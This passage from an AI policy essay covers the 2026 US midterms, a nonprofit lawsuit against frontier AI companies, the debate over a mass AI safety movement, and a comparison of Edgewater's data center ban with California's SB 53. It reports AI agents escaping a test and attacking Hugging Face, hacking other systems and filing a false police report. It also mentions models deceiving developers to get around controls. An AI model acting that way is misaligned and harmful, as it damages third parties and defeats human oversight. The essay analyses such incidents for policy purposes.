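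Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided votes only in some local races and ballot measures. WilmerHale gives AI more weight, calling it a "newly prominent issue" that both Republicans and Democrats raised when discussing job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* goes further and credits the Democrats' victories partly to voters' anxiety about AI. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, makes a similar claim about data centers in key races.

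In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But people can call several issues major, and many of these voters may have planned to vote the same way anyway. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) more plausibly argue that AI touched on issues that did decide votes, such as the economy and a sense that government serves the rich. Democrats clearly thought AI was a useful theme, since they ran ads against tech or data centers in more than 130 federal and governors' races.

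Whatever moved voters, the Democrats' win changes what Congress can do. Rijo (2026), in *Democrats win Congress*, expects it to upend Republican plans for preemption. Hashim predicts that a bill requiring the government to test and approve the most powerful models will pass early in 2027. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so on WilmerHale's count Democrats would need five Republican votes. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need 12 Republican senators and 34 Republican representatives to override him. Irwin and colleagues also expect the Democrats to split, because many different kinds of Democrat won. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that the party can't wait until 2028 to deliver.

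### Asking a judge to stop the companies

In November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, an approach that does not require majority support. The plaintiffs in *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* are Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, the child safety group Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. The California law they rely on lets private groups challenge unlawful or unfair business practices and lets a judge order a company to stop them, but it does not provide for damages.

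Much of their evidence comes from the companies. They quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25%. They also cite Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. They list incidents, starting with the July attack on Hugging Face. They allege that AI agents also tried to hack a digital library at the University of New Mexico, got into an Australian government health database and sent Philadelphia police a false report.

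These incidents provide some of the specifics that the 2023 pause letter lacked, since each has a date, a victim and a company behind it. But the plaintiffs are still asking companies to stop their main business, and they face legal obstacles. Under California law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging, though a nonprofit can sometimes meet that test by showing that it diverted staff to respond. Judges can also decline a case that would require them to run a complex policy better left to legislators. A judge who did order a freeze would have to decide which models count as new and what would make one safe enough, with no agency to help.

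The suit could help careful governance even if the plaintiffs lose. If it survives the companies' first motions to dismiss, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents about testing and past incidents, which outsiders rarely see.

### The case for a mass movement

Until recently, people who worried about advanced AI mostly worked quietly, as government advisers or as researchers inside AI companies. Social Change Lab's 2025 report called this work "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy," according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. The gains from this work proved fragile. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he rescinded President Biden's 2023 order, which had imposed reporting duties on frontier developers. In Europe, officials moved to weaken and delay parts of the EU's AI Act. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US also draws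 a lesson from the climate movement, which learned from oil companies' conduct not to let an industry define the problem.

Campaigners' public victories can be fragile too. In 2019, after a campaign by 26 local organizations, San Francisco became the first US city to ban its own agencies from using facial recognition. In March 2024, voters loosened the city's oversight of police surveillance tools, and a lawsuit that year alleged that police had evaded the ban by having others run searches for them. Some gains from insider work have lasted. Britain's AI Security Institute still tests frontier models, and California's SB 53 grew out of a report by experts whom Governor Gavin Newsom convened after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024. Both kinds of gain are safer when a statute protects them and officials want to keep them.

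Pause advocates also argue that only organized voters can match the industry's money. The 2026 elections partly support this. Voters beat developers in dozens of towns despite having far less to spend. In the congressional races, though, much of the safety side's money came from large donors, including Anthropic, so wealthy opponents can also match the industry.

A larger difficulty is finding a goal the voters could organize around. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the Social Change Lab report, told Transformer that the climate movement can hold radicals and moderates together because they all want to limit warming. AI's critics have no such common goal. AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* proposes one, treating AI as a fight over economic power and joining movements against "tech oligarchy." Brookings quotes Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, making nearly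 the same complaint about the power of a few firms. The goal could therefore draw in both parties, but breaking up an AI company would not make its models easier to control.

So far, public anger about AI has helped careful governance most when it was directed at a specific harm. In October 2023, students at a New Jersey high school discovered that classmates had used AI to make fake nude images of them. Survivors and their families campaigned alongside advocacy groups, and in May 2025 the Take It Down Act became law. It makes it a federal crime to publish such images without consent and requires platforms to remove them quickly. Civil liberties groups fear that people will abuse the removal process to suppress lawful speech, but the law has a defined target and a way to enforce it.

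Allies in office have also helped, and Blackburn's reversal is the clearest case. From January, Democrats will chair the committees that can issue subpoenas. WilmerHale expects the new chairs to ask AI companies how they test models before release and monitor them afterward.

The third possible benefit is time for rules to catch up, but no protest is known to have delayed frontier AI by a meaningful amount. According to Hashim, Goldman Sachs warned investors after the election that temporary moratoriums could affect about 45% of planned growth in US data center capacity. If the whole world lost 45% of its planned growth, the industry would reach any given level of computing about eight months later, assuming Epoch AI's estimated doubling time of nine months. The real delay would be much shorter, because the warning covered only the United States and many projects would wait or move. Any extra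 time also has to be used well. Cambridge's pause on gene splicing was worthwhile because a review board used it to write rules.

### Leicht's case against one

Leicht, who writes about AI policy, published the essay against building a safety movement in September 2025. Leicht argued that the public already favored AI rules and that its support was valuable because it looked spontaneous. Senators killed the proposed 2025 ban on state AI laws because they believed the public anger at it was genuine. Leicht warned that if opponents could trace such pressure to a few safety donors, officials would learn to dismiss all of it.

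Critics did use that attack in 2026, most loudly against Humans First, the conservative group that grew out of a safety nonprofit. The attack may have driven away the group's left wing. It doesn't seem to have persuaded politicians that the public's anger was fake, since both parties spent the autumn competing to appeal to it.

Leicht's second worry was that a mass movement would keep asking for the wrong things. A movement needs a simple demand that stays the same, while useful AI policy has to change with the technology. Had campaigners rallied in 2023 around a pause at the level of GPT-4, Leicht points out, their demand would have been unworkable two years later. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design without losing their followers because everyone could count road deaths, but there is no such count for a reduction in the risk of extinction.

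The bills introduced in September 2026 give this worry some support. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence in Congress, and the MP Alex Sobel proposed one in the British Parliament. A ban would be hard to enforce because there is no agreed test for when a system becomes superintelligent. Still, the simple demand for a ban has not replaced more detailed demands. Humans First organized Trump's allies to support testing before release, which is close to what safety experts want.

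Leicht also expected protesters' mistakes to discredit experts, because most people can't tell one AI safety group from another. The firebombing of Sam Altman's home in April 2026 was a severe test of that prediction. Five months later, warnings from researchers at the leading companies reached a far larger audience than earlier ones had, and a Republican senator took them seriously. Both should have been less likely if the attack had discredited experts.

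Leicht would prefer to see narrow organizations instead, each speaking for one group about its own problem, such as artists on copyright or young people on sexual images of children. The unions' contracts and the Take It Down Act suggest that this approach works. But it doesn't cover loss of control over AI, which threatens everyone and is not the particular problem of any existing group.

### How opposition can do harm

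Public pressure can end useful tools as well as harmful ones. In 2023 critics attacked a tool that New Zealand's health service used to order its surgical waiting lists, because it took ethnicity into account to offset existing inequalities. Opponents could fairly argue that clinical need should come first, but a review found the tool ethically justifiable. In August 2024, after a political row, the service said it would drop the tool anyway.

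Campaigners may also push AI development toward places with laxer rules. Developers have moved data center projects from one American town to another, as Microsoft did in Wisconsin, but that case doesn't show the new site had laxer rules. No company is known to have moved frontier model training abroad because of protests.

Opposition may also make companies more secretive. In Peculiar, Missouri, though, the secrecy came first and helped cause the opposition. Nondisclosure agreements kept elected officials from telling residents about a $1.5 billion data center planned by Diode Ventures. Residents organized with help from a campaigner in Indiana, and in October 2024 the town's board removed data centers from its permitted land uses. Leicht raises the more serious possibility that AI companies might keep their best models for internal use, where outsiders can't examine them. No company is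 known to have done so in response to a protest.

False claims are easier to find. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, told Transformer that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would attract many people who misunderstand the problem, citing the dispute over data centers' water use as an example. No AI law is known to rest mainly on a false claim. But a campaign that exaggerates water use can push a developer toward air cooling, which uses more electricity, and the complaint about electricity use is better supported.

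The best-documented harm is polarization. Newsweek rated every member of Congress on five AI subjects, from 1 for a skeptic to 5 for a booster. The parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but on data centers, which have drawn the largest protests, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Trump's support for the industry probably did as much to separate the parties as the protesters did, and Republican officials such as Governor Greg Abbott of Texas have also ordered data center pauses. But if members of Congress come to see frontier AI safety as part of the data center fight, a bipartisan testing law will be harder to pass.

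### A data center ban and a reporting law compared

In November 2026, Edgewater, a small city in Florida, voted overwhelmingly to add a data center ban to its charter, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). SB 53, California's frontier AI law, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish how they test for catastrophic risks, such as an AI-aided attack that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. All developers covered by the law must report certain safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days.

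| Risk | Edgewater's ban | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, water use and lost land in the city | Prevents them | No effect |
| Higher electricity bills | Little effect, since utilities spread costs over a much wider area | No effect |
| Jobs lost to AI | No effect | No effect |
| A model that helps someone make a biological weapon | No effect | The developer must explain how it tests for this, but may still release the model |
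| AI agents that escape a test and attack another company | No effect | The developer must report some incidents afterward |

The July attack on Hugging Face shows the limits of both Edgewater's ban and SB 53. The ban could not have prevented it, because OpenAI would have trained the agents elsewhere. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a reportable incident if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt in July. OpenAI would have had to report the attack only if it met another part of the definition, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Reporting also depends on the company noticing the attack, and the nonprofits suing OpenAI allege that it took days to do so. Preventing such an attack would take stronger rules on how companies contain models during testing before release.

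Edgewater's ban is easier to enforce than California's SB 53, since anyone can see whether a data center is going up, while California has to rely on what developers tell it. But SB 53 is easier to correct, because from 2027 a state agency must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. Edgewater would have to hold another public vote to change its charter, even to allow a quiet data center that recycled its water and paid for its own power.

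A city's data center ban doesn't conflict with a state's AI reporting law, and a voter can reasonably want both. However, Trump's December 2025 order targeted state AI laws but mostly spared state rules on data centers. The White House thus tried to weaken laws that do at least something about frontier models, while leaving local opponents largely free to pursue bans that do almost nothing about them.
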